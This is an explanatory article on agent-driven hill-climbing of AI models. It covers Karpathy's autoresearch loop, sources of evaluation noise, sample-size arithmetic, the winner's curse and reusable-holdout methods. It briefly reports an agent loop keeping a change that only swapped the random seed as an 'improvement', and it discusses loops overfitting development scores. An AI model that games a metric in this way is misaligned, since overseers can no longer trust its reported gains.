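# Hill-climbing on AI models: why evaluation is hard and why it takes more steering than coding to a goal

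## What is hill-climbing on a model, and how does it differ from coding to a goal?

Hill-climbing is a way of improving an AI model by trial. Someone changes the model or how it learns, measures the result, keeps the change if the score rose, and repeats the process. The name comes from a walker in fog who cannot see the summit and so takes any step that leads upward. Researchers have long done this by hand, but during 2026 many of them began giving the whole process to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write code, run it and act on the output. An agent will repeat the process hundreds of times with nobody present.

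The same kind of agents also write ordinary software, and a programmer can often give one a task with a clear end and come back when it has finished. People disagree about whether agents can be left alone in the same way when hill-climbing on a model. Some argue that they can't, because the score is often noisy, less reliable after repeated use, or a poor measure of what people want, so someone has to keep watching and correcting. Others point to loops that ran for days without correction and produced real gains.

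### Training, evaluating, choosing

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. During training, a program feeds the model a great deal of text, compares each prediction with what came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the function to make the true continuation more probable. People choose the training recipe, which includes the data, the size of the model and the learning rate (how large each adjustment is).

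An evaluation, or eval, is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading them, and a metric is the number it produces. For example, an evaluation might be five hundred arithmetic problems with an answer key, with the percentage of right answers as the metric. A candidate is one changed version of the model or recipe. In an optimisation loop, an agent repeatedly proposes a candidate, tests it, and keeps or discards it without waiting for a person.

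Careful researchers split their evaluation tasks into a development set and a held-out set. The loop can score recipes on the development set any number of times, and it uses those scores to pick winners. It has no access to the held-out set, which people use afterwards to check whether the gains are real, since a recipe may have won because of quirks in the development tasks. Improving on the tasks used for selection without improving on new ones is called overfitting.

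### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known optimisation loop is small enough to describe whole. Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, a code repository that he published in March of that year, gives an agent a small but real training program for a language model and lets it experiment overnight. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees and later ran AI at Tesla. Three files do the work:

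- `prepare.py` holds the data, the tokenizer (which cuts text into short pieces called tokens) and the evaluation. The agent may not change it.
- `train.py` holds the model's design, the optimiser that does the nudging, and the training procedure. This is the only file the agent edits, and it may edit anything in it.
- `program.md` holds instructions in plain English. The human writes and revises this one.

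In each round, the agent picks a change, such as a higher learning rate, and edits the training file. It then trains a new model for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding start-up. The frozen evaluator computes the metric, validation bits per byte, on text the model did not train on. If the result is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the change and the next round builds on it. Otherwise, the agent restores the previous version. Karpathy expects about twelve rounds an hour, or about a hundred overnight.

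The five-minute training limit makes very different candidates comparable. A larger model gets through less text in that time, so it does better only if the benefit of its size outweighs the loss of training text. Karpathy acknowledges that the limit also means results from different machines can't be compared. In addition, the loop searches for the recipe that works best in five minutes of training, which may not be the one that works best over five days.

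The metric rests on a simple quantity. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as *p* shrinks. The documentation of nanochat, the larger Karpathy project from which autoresearch takes its training code, gives the rest of the calculation:

bits per byte = (sum of the losses over all tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes of text)

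Dividing by ln 2 converts the losses into bits, and the score is the number of bits per byte of text, where lower is better. A byte is roughly one English letter. Counting bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair if a change alters how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose the model gives probability 1/16 to the correct four-letter token. The loss is ln 16, or 4 bits, spread over 4 bytes, which makes 1 bit per byte.

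The loop consults the same validation text after every run. In the terms above, that text is therefore a development set, whatever its name.

### What the loop found

VentureBeat reported that the agent completed 126 experiments in one overnight run and lowered the metric from 0.9979 to 0.9697. This 2.8% drop means that the typical probability the model gave to each correct byte rose from about 50.1% to 51.1%. When one user asked Karpathy whether anybody would notice such a difference, he replied that the loop was optimising performance for a given amount of computing, and that "these are real and substantial gains".

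The longer run is better evidence because the agent's changes also improved training on a larger model than the one it had worked on. Karpathy let a private version of the loop run for two days on a 12-layer model, where it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied them to a 24-layer model and measured the "time to GPT-2", which is how long a machine with eight GPUs takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The models are compared on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, where Karpathy logs the records, the agent's changes alone cut the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. He trained the model five times to confirm the result, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, compared with 0.2565 for GPT-2.

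So the gains carried over to a model twice as deep and held on a different metric from the one the published loop uses. Karpathy had also believed the project was already well tuned. Training a model to GPT-2's level is now cheap, which helps explain why an agent can afford to search for improvements. Karpathy, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), puts the original training cost at about $43,000 and his own, in January 2026, at about $73.

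In nanochat's list, the record just before the agent's cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in early March by switching to a different collection of training text. That was proportionally more than twice the agent's gain. Karpathy had tried several other collections without success before a contributor, ddudek, found the one that worked. In the published version of autoresearch, the data sits in the file that the agent isn't allowed to edit.

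*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics complained Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of methods in which a program searches automatically for good model designs and settings. AutoML systems mostly choose their next trial by random variation or by algorithms modelled on evolution. Karpathy answered that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments, and that the older search over model designs was "totally useless by comparison". He describes the agent's abilities fairly, but by his own account many of the changes it made out of the box were adjustments to existing settings, which is closer to what the critics described.

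In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect reports that by August 2026 it had run 18 models through 153 attempts at a related contest, which is to train a small model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. Each agent's opening instructions were never to stop or ask for input. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reduced the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726 in just under nine days, against a human record of 2,600. No run produced a fundamentally new method.

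### Two assignments side by side

Suppose an agent gets two tasks, "make this failing test pass" and "make this model explain things better". A software test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer, so the first task has a stated finishing condition, which makes it a goal-directed coding task. Karpathy's loop falls between the two tasks.

| | "Make this failing test pass" | Karpathy's loop | "Make this model explain things better" |
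|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing condition | The test passes | None; the number could always be lower | None, and no agreed number either |
| Cost and delay of a check | Usually seconds, at almost no cost | Five minutes of one GPU | Retrain the model, collect explanations, have someone grade them: hours or days |
| Repeatability | Usually the same result every time | Close, but not identical | The training, the model's answers and the graders all vary |
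| What a failure points to | Often a line of code and a wrong value | A number that did not fall | A lower average, from any of several causes |

The second assignment is difficult even before the first experiment, because somebody has to choose what to measure. An explanation that suits a surgeon will confuse a ten-year-old, and one that both enjoy may be wrong. The measure has to be a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what people care about. It could be the share of readers who pass a quiz afterwards, or the score given by a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Somewhat different explanations would do well on each, and neither proxy has a set score at which the model explains well enough.

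Results are less repeatable even when the metric is clean. Karpathy trained one recipe seven times without changing anything, and three of the models fell short of the GPT-2 mark, although the average reached it.

The last row of the table matters most to an agent working alone. A failing test may show that the code returned 11 instead of 12, and on which line. When a candidate scores worse, the idea may be bad, it may be good but need a different learning rate, or the agent may have implemented it incorrectly. Prime Intellect found that weaker models treated their own crashes as proof against an idea. One of them, Grok 4.5, twice rejected a technique called row normalisation because of errors in its own code.

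The comparison is somewhat unfair to models because it sets an easy programming task against a vague piece of model work. Many software tasks are just as vague, such as "make the app pleasant to use", and wrong code can pass its tests. Model work can also have a finishing condition, such as "reach the GPT-2 mark in under two hours". Some projects combine an open-ended measure with pass-or-fail tests. Simon Willison describes an agent that ran the autoresearch pattern on Liquid, Shopify's template software, and made it 53% faster on benchmarks. Speed could be improved with no natural end point, while 974 existing tests caught any change that broke something. Willison thinks the work would have been impossible without the tests. *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization* describes a similar set-up for file compression, with one number to improve within pass-or-fail limits, and contrasts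 it with the commands that keep a coding agent working towards a goal.

The assignments differ more in whether the agent has a quick, dependable check and a stopping point than in whether it works on code or on a model. Karpathy gave his loop a check that was mostly quick and dependable, but no stopping point.

### What steering consists of

Steering is human direction during the work. The work begins when somebody takes on the assignment, so steering includes choosing a metric or, when coding to a goal, writing the test. Steering has four parts.

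The first is the metric. Someone has to choose it, and fix it if it turns out to be misleading. Karpathy chose bits per byte and put the calculation where the agent could not edit it.

Direction means deciding where to search. In autoresearch, a person sets it in the instruction file, which Karpathy deliberately kept bare to see what the agent would do by default. In a Hacker News discussion, he wrote that models seem "cagy" and "scared" when given a very open-ended problem. He attributed the lack of novel research about equally to the models' limits and to people's lack of skill in using them. He had some early success with a "chief scientist", a second agent that reviewed past results and listed experiments for others to run. If this works well, an agent could provide some of the direction instead of a person.

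The acceptance step has to reject false gains. The loop's rule accepts any change that produces a lower number, and a commenter in the same discussion pointed out that one "improvement" it kept had only replaced the random seed 42 with 137. The seed only fixes the random numbers used in training, so nobody learned anything about training from the change. Karpathy applies a stricter rule to nanochat itself. He weighs a gain against the ugliness of the code it needs, and he wants each change to work at every model size. OpenAI took similar care in its own model-training contest, where staff judged and independently reproduced every record, according to its report *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

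A person also decides when to end the night's run, because the published instructions tell the agent to carry on without asking whether it should. For the 1.80-hour record, Karpathy had a finer decision to make about when to stop shortening the training. The CORE score left room to cut more, but the model's validation loss was only just better than the previous record's, 0.71808 against 0.71854, and he judged that more trimming was "not worth splitting hairs".

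### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that hill-climbing needs more steering than coding may mean either of two things. The weaker version is that people have to supply judgement when the metric is noisy, overused or a poor proxy for the goal. This is hard to deny, but it isn't specific to models. An agent trying to speed up a website would need the same help if its timer were faulty. It is still an open question how often the metrics for models are bad, and how much human work it takes to make up for them.

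The strong form of the claim is that improving a model always takes more human direction than coding to a goal, however good the metric. One clear counterexample would disprove it, and the two-day run may be one. In the post that Kahn quotes, Karpathy generalizes broadly from his loop, saying that a swarm of agents can take on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or one with a more efficient substitute. His claim depends heavily on that condition, and "make this model explain things better" does not meet it as it stands.

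A defender of the strong form could argue that the two-day run had plenty of human direction, most of it early. Karpathy decided what to measure before the agent began and confirmed the result after it finished. But a coding task also needs early direction, because someone has to write the test. A fair comparison would take tasks of similar difficulty and count the human hours each required from assignment to accepted result. Counting only the interruptions would make autoresearch seem to need almost no human work, and would leave out the years Karpathy spent training small models by hand, which taught him what to freeze.

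## How big must a gain be before a score can show it?

Suppose a loop tests a model on 500 questions, changes the training recipe, and tests the new model on the same questions. The score rises from 60% to 61%, which is five more right answers. It might have moved that much even if the recipe had stayed the same, but a rule like Karpathy's, which accepts any improvement, would keep the change. Noise is variation that doesn't come from a real difference in quality, and nobody can trust a gain until they know how large the noise is.

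### Where the noise comes from

Some of it comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Another 500 questions from that population would be slightly easier or harder for this model, so its score would change.

The model's answers also vary. A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its calculated probabilities, so it may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. The score from a single run differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation between runs still exceeded 1.5 points when they set the temperature,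 which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero. Papers often report improvements of two or three points from single runs, and luck could produce many of those.

Training also adds randomness, because the seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. This is why three of Karpathy's seven identical training runs fell short of the GPT-2 mark. Scores vary even within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared the last 30 checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model with a billion parameters. The highest and lowest accuracy on a set of science questions differed by 1.7 points, although training had almost finished.

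A judge model may grade the same answer differently on a second reading. It may also consistently favour a certain style, a bias that does not average out. Finally, a good agent that writes and runs programs can fail because its machine is short of memory.

Repetition helps with some of these sources more than others:

| Source of noise | More questions | Repeated answers | Repeated training runs |
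|---|---|---|---|
| Which questions were sampled | Reduce it | No effect | No effect |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Training seed | Reduce only the part that differs between questions | No effect | Reduce it |
| Randomness in the judge's grades | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Machines | Reduce random faults only | Reduce random faults only | Reduce random faults only |

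More questions do little to reduce the uncertainty from the training seed, because a lucky seed can raise the score on many questions at once. A thousand questions will measure one lucky model precisely, but they won't show whether the training recipe is good. Machines can cause a similar problem. A crash may happen at random, but a memory limit that is too low affects every repeat.

### The arithmetic of a one-point gain

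The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 500 questions and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points. The true score is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time, so this model's true score is probably between 56% and 64%.

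The difference between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores have errors. If the models answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.2²), or 3.1 points. The difference would have to exceed about 6 points to pass the usual 5% test, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

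A paired comparison does better because it gives both models the same questions and compares their answers one question at a time. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so only the disagreements matter. If the models disagree on a share *d* of the *n* questions and their scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √(*d* ÷ *n*). With 10% disagreement, that is 1.4 points. The five-answer gain might then consist of 28 questions that only the new model got right and 23 that only the old one did. In 51 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven happens more than half the time.

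So how many questions would make a true one-point gain visible? An experimenter has to choose how often to tolerate two kinds of mistake, which are seeing a gain that isn't there and missing one that is. The convention is to accept a 5% chance of the former and a 20% chance of the latter. Catching a real gain 80% of the time is known as 80% power. For the paired comparison, this gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* ÷ gain²

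or 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.01², about 7,800 questions. Because the formula squares the gain, a gain half as large needs four times as many questions. In Miller's own example, a three-point gain needs 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. With 500 questions and 10% disagreement, the smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection is 4 points.

A disagreement rate of 10% is also optimistic. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. At a pass rate of 60%, this implies that two models disagree on about 24% of questions, so detecting a one-point gain would take nearly 19,000 questions.

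Much of this disagreement comes from randomness in the models' answers, which can be reduced by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that an unpaired comparison at a 50% pass rate needs a gap of 11 points to pass the 5% test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. In Wang's comparisons, randomness in the answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions, so repeating the questions often helps.

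Repeating each question helps only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would leave it at 6.6 points, and only more questions could lower it further. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Doing so changes the behaviour under test, and it may only turn a question that the model gets right 60% of the time into one that it always gets right. The noise within each question's answers then becomes variation between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce.

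All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions, but they concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong together. When Miller allowed for this with real results from Anthropic's models, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### A ten-point rise on 89 tasks

Evaluations of agents are usually much smaller, because each task needs its own working environment and tests. *Terminal-Bench* 2.0, a well-known evaluation in which agents work by typing commands into a terminal, has 89 tasks.

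Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, used it for hill-climbing. Cline's *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents* describes how its engineers raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 47% to 57% in January 2026. They kept the same model and changed its harness, the program that gives it tools and instructions. Four people contributed over a couple of weeks.

On 89 tasks, a ten-point rise is about nine more successes. If each score came from a single run, the two scores have standard errors of 5.3 and 5.2 points, and their unpaired difference has a standard error of 7.5 points. The rise is then about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

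Much therefore depends on how many times Cline ran each task. Cline's account gives the two scores but not that number, and *Cline Improves AI Agent Benchmark From 47% to 57% Via Hill Climbing* (2026), a summary of the guide that the company published in February, doesn't give it either. The guide, Ara Khan's *A practical guide to hill climbing*, recommends a measure called pass@k for noisy results. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, so it shows what an agent can do with several chances. Averaging the attempts is a better way to find out how often an agent succeeds at the first attempt.

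Cline later published figures in *Open-sourcing evals for open-weight agents* that show how misleading a single run can be. Two runs of an identical build with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44.9% and 53.9%, and 22 tasks switched between pass and fail. Five identical runs with MiniMax M3 ranged from 43.8% to 56.2%, a wider gap than the rise in question.

If 22 tasks change result between two single-attempt runs of the same agent, with gains and losses equally likely, the total will typically move by roughly √22, or 4.7 tasks. A rise of nine tasks is 1.9 times that, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If Cline had averaged five attempts at every task, the same rise would be more than four times the noise, and there would be little doubt that the new harness did better on these 89 tasks. Cline did not report the number of attempts, so the evidence could be anything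 from suggestive to strong. Opus 4.5's results may also have varied less than those of the models in the reruns, which would make the noise smaller.

Entries on the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard are meant to include five attempts per task, but the top two in mid-2026, at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0, were still too close to tell apart. Wang criticises the benchmark's paper for calculating its margins from reruns alone. Those margins show how far a score would move if the agent tried the same 89 tasks again, but not how the agent would do on 89 different ones. Anyone running a hill-climbing loop needs both estimates, or the loop may overfit to the 89 tasks.

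Noise can also lead to false explanations. Cline tried cutting the middle out of very long tool outputs before the model read them. After this and later changes, the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 48.3% to 41.6%, and Cline said this was because DeepSeek's models had been using the deleted text. That may be true, but three runs of an identical build with this model scored 38.2%, 44.9% and 48.3%, so the fall could be noise. The evidence of a real change is stronger for GLM-5.1, which rose from 48.3% to 57.3%, while its three identical runs stayed between 46.1% and 49.4%. An agent in charge of the loop might have built a separate harness for DeepSeek because of a difference that could have disappeared in the next run.

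When a failure has a visible cause, a fix can be checked while relying less on the score. In a later project, Cline let an agent work for 17 hours on improving the harness for another model, Kimi K3. The agent noticed that one task had ended after 7.6 seconds without ever calling the model, traced this to a bug in how the harness handled the @ sign, and fixed it with one line. Confirming that fix doesn't take thousands of tasks, because the log shows what went wrong and the new run shows that it now works. Changing the learning rate, by contrast, makes the model slightly different everywhere, so the score is the only evidence that the change helped.

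### The same test on a bigger machine

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power and stopped any task that went over. The loosest had no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, and the gap between leading models is often smaller than that.

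Anthropic found that extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that no longer crashed still failed. Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier. Agents could install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory, which let them solve tasks that they couldn't solve before.

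On SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic's staff also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they didn't measure this formally. They recommend scepticism about leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

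This effect is easier to control within one team's loop than between companies. If every candidate runs under the same limits, most of the effect cancels out of the comparison. But a team may change the limits along with the agent, as Cline did. *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway* (Khan, 2026) says that the team first scored about 43% on Terminal-Bench, then gave the tasks more memory and processing power, lengthened the time limits and adjusted how much the model reasoned. Khan does not separate the effects of these changes. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* (Lambert) reports that time limits three to five times as long raised the Terminal-Bench 2 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 6 to 15 points. Part of Cline's ten-point gain may therefore have come from the extra time and computing resources. Those changes would also help users whose tasks had been timing out, but they don't improve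 the agent itself.

The company that serves the model may also matter. Cline ran the same build with GLM-5.2 through two services and scored 74.2% with one and 61.8% with the other. It concluded that the choice of service "alone was worth 11 tasks". But in its list of reruns, scores for that model with a single build ranged from 56.2% to 74.2%, which weakens the conclusion. If the comparison rests on one run per service, the difference is 1.8 standard errors.

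The Terminal-Bench team has since removed some of this noise. In May 2026, it revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and pass rates rose most on tasks where agents had been failing because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the team adopted Anthropic's method of running each task with plenty of spare resources and choosing a limit that doesn't affect the result. The new version has fewer time-outs and errors than the one before.

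### Evaluations that separate models

A loop can also look for an evaluation on which good and bad candidates score further apart. Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, says the main benefit of a good internal evaluation to a laboratory is the statistical power to decide between models. Some evaluations are much noisier than others. When the Olmo 3 team ran 14 models three times each, the standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.22 on MMLU, a much longer general-knowledge test. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was noisy until the team averaged ten runs.

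Low noise is not enough if every model gets nearly the same score, so Heineman and colleagues measured both signal and noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores. They then tested whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts if a cheap experiment will give the same answer as an expensive one.

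For this they used models of several sizes, trained on 25 different collections of text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models ranked the two in the same order as models with a billion parameters. The share of pairs on which the rankings agree is the evaluation's decision accuracy, and random ranking would give 50%. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between evaluations, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

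The most effective way to raise the ratio was to change the metric. Small models rarely get the final answer right on a set of difficult mathematics problems, so counting correct answers ranked the collections no better than chance, with a decision accuracy of 51%. When Heineman and colleagues instead measured bits per byte on the correct solutions, decision accuracy rose to 90%. Across all 30 evaluations, it rose from 77.0% to 83.7%. A small model's bits per byte starts improving long before the model can pass a test, which helps explain why five-minute training runs can be informative in Karpathy's loop. But bits per byte is a proxy for correct answers, and the switch did not help on a few evaluations.

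Adding bad questions can make a test worse. MMLU consists of many subject tests, and the 16 with the best ratios had a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the whole set. Half of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors were also among the 20 with the worst ratios.

A low ratio is a particular risk for evaluations of open-ended work. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) gives agents 40 scientific research tasks and uses a judge model to grade their reports, so that self-improving research agents can be scored automatically. It tested four agents built on the same underlying model. They scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, with no reliable difference between any two. The four may be equally good, but if one is better, a loop could not reliably identify it from these scores.

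### Repeat the test or try another idea?

Every repeat uses time and money that could have gone to a new idea. A full run of Terminal-Bench took Cline 40 to 50 minutes, and its cheapest run with Kimi K3 cost about $50. In the 17-hour project, repeated evaluation runs used 600 million of the billion tokens. A team whose agent passes about half of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks would need about 220 runs of each version to detect a one-point gain with 80% power. At $50 a run, that is $11,000 per version, and the result would apply only to those 89 tasks. Lambert estimates that thoroughly testing one model on a modern set of agent evaluations costs more than $100,000.

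Few teams will spend that much to detect a one-point gain, so they have to divide the budget. A hundred runs can test a hundred ideas once or 25 ideas four times, and averaging four runs halves the random error in a score. Testing many ideas once makes sense if a few of them bring large gains, but if the gains are small, the ideas that score best will mostly have done so by luck.

It is often best to test every change once and retest only those that look good. Suppose that, as in Karpathy's two-day run, 20 of 700 ideas really help, and that a single test has 80% power at the 5% level. About 16 of the 20 will pass, but so will about 17 of the 680 useless ideas, because half of the 5% of false alarms look like gains. About half of the accepted changes will therefore be worthless. Retesting the 33 winners adds about 5% more tests and leaves about 13 good ideas and, on average, less than one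 bad one. (Keeping only the best of many scores causes a further distortion.) Karpathy's five confirming runs tested his agent's changes as a package, so they are good evidence that the package works, but some of the changes in it may do nothing.

Repeating a test is much harder when each repeat needs a training run. Retesting a change to a harness takes only another evaluation run. After changing a training recipe, researchers can ask the trained model more questions fairly easily, but they need another training run to find out whether the seed was lucky.

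Suppose changing only the random seed moves a model's score by half a point. If two recipes are trained once each, the measured difference between them then has an error of 0.7 points, however many questions the models answer. Detecting a one-point gain with 80% power would take at least four training runs of each recipe, or at least 16 of each if the seed moves the score by a full point. The eight runs in the first case take 40 minutes in Karpathy's loop and more than 14 hours at the scale of his 1.80-hour record. For the largest models, nobody can afford to train eight times to check one idea.

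Developers therefore test on small models and hope that the ranking holds for large ones. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models that differed only in their starting numbers or the order of their data. The evaluations on which these models' scores varied most were largely the same ones on which scores varied most between the last checkpoints of a single run. Developers can thus use one run to identify evaluations that are too noisy, which takes less compute than training many models. Averaging the last few checkpoints, which needs no extra training, also raised decision accuracy on the combined 30 evaluations by 2.4 points. Averaging cannot correct for lucky starting numbers or a lucky data order, though, because all the checkpoints of a run share them.

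## What happens to a score that is consulted hundreds of times?

A single lucky score does little harm if somebody retests it. A loop that runs all night picks the highest of hundreds of scores, which is likely to be a lucky one. The agent also reads the scores as it works, so its later candidates may suit the development tasks in particular. We can calculate quite precisely how much harm luck does. Fitting to the tasks has turned out to do less harm in practice than theory allows.

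### A hundred useless changes

Suppose an agent scores a baseline once and then tries 100 changes, none of which makes any difference. Every score is the same true value plus independent noise. The agent stores the best score so far and keeps any change that scores higher.

The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline. The loop keeps the second only if it has the highest of three scores, which is a 1 in 3 chance, and the hundredth only if it has the highest of 101. The expected number of kept changes is therefore

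1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The log will contain about four improvements, most of them early. A chart of the best score will rise quickly and then flatten, much as it would if the agent had made real progress and then run out of ideas.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise in one score has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, an agent that tries 100 changes that do nothing and reports the best score will show an average gain of about 3.5 points. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth. It happened on a small scale when Karpathy's loop kept a new random seed as an improvement.

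An inflated record also blocks real progress. Suppose the next change raises the true score by 1.4 points, or one unit of noise. If the record is 2.5 units too high, the change needs another 1.5 units of luck to beat it, which will happen about 7% of the time. The loop could retest the current best alongside every candidate, but it would also need to require a minimum margin, because keeping whichever scored higher would let through about half of all useless changes.

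In most loops, every candidate answers the same questions, which inflates the winner's score less, as in any paired comparison. If each candidate had its own 500 questions, with a standard error of 2.2 points, the best of 100 useless candidates would score about 5.5 points too high. If they share the questions and any two candidates disagree on 10% of them, the noise that differs between candidates is only about 1 point, and the winner scores about 2.5 points too high. The loop would still keep about 4.2 changes, because that number depends only on the order of the scores.

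Sharing questions makes some of the luck harder to detect, however. The winner scores higher partly because its answers happen to suit these questions, and it keeps that advantage whenever the agent reruns the test. Only new questions will expose it. A candidate also usually builds on the current best and inherits most of its answers, so luck on the few questions where the two differ is enough for it to win. The loop can then keep more than four useless changes, and the lucky gains from each add up.

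### What a three-point gain is worth

An experimenter can correct for the winner's curse by considering how large real effects usually are. Suppose the true effects of an agent's changes are spread around zero with standard deviation *t*, and the noise has standard deviation *s*. If both follow normal distributions, then

expected true gain = observed gain × *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*²)

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. With *t* = 0.5 points and *s* = 1.4 points, it is 0.11, so the expected true gain behind an observed gain of 3 points is about 0.34 points. Most of the observed gain is probably luck, because useless changes that score well by luck are much more common than changes that truly add 3 points.

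Rerunning the unchanged baseline gives an estimate of *s*, and subtracting *s*² from the variance of the candidates' observed gains gives an estimate of *t*². If the estimates are right, the correction holds no matter how many candidates the agent tried.

The formula also helps to decide whether to use a budget of 100 runs to test 100 ideas once each or 25 ideas four times each. With the same *t* and *s*, the best of the 100 ideas will show a gain of about 3.7 points, of which 0.42 points are real. If all the noise averages out over repeated runs, the best of the 25 will show a gain of only 1.7 points, but 0.57 points of that are real, so testing fewer ideas would produce the better model.

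But the normal distribution is a strong assumption. If a few changes are far better than the rest, as switching the training text was for nanochat, the formula discounts the largest gains too heavily.

### When earlier scores shape later candidates

An agent could have written those 100 useless changes before the first test, but in practice it uses each score to choose the next candidate. This allows adaptive overfitting, in which information about the development tasks leaks into the candidates through the scores.

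If the candidates are fixed in advance, the largest error among *k* scores on *n* questions grows roughly as √(log *k* ÷ *n*), so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 increases it by about 40%. If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as √(*k* ÷ *n*), and the same change makes it ten times as large.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that does this. A contestant in a prediction competition knows nothing about the thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels. The contestant submits random sets of guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes their majority answer for each label. Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, the vote would score about 57%, compared with about 52% for the luckiest single submission. On new data,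 it would do no better than chance.

A score that is consulted repeatedly can become inflated even when nobody is trying to game it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation of an analyst following a common routine. The analyst has 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label. The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, uses the held-out data to check each correlation, and combines the 500 strongest attributes into one classifier. The labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst's classifier still scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set, because the held-out set had helped to choose the attributes.

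### Two ways to ration a score

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The analyst may study the training data freely, but a program controls access to the held-out set. Their main version, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. Somebody sets a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget for how many overfitted results the program will correct.
2. For each candidate, the program compares the average score on the training data with the average on the held-out set.
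3. If the difference is within the tolerance, the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the held-out score with a little random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the tolerance, so no answer depends much on any single held-out example. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if the held-out set is large enough, every answer is very likely to be close to the truth until the budget runs out. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

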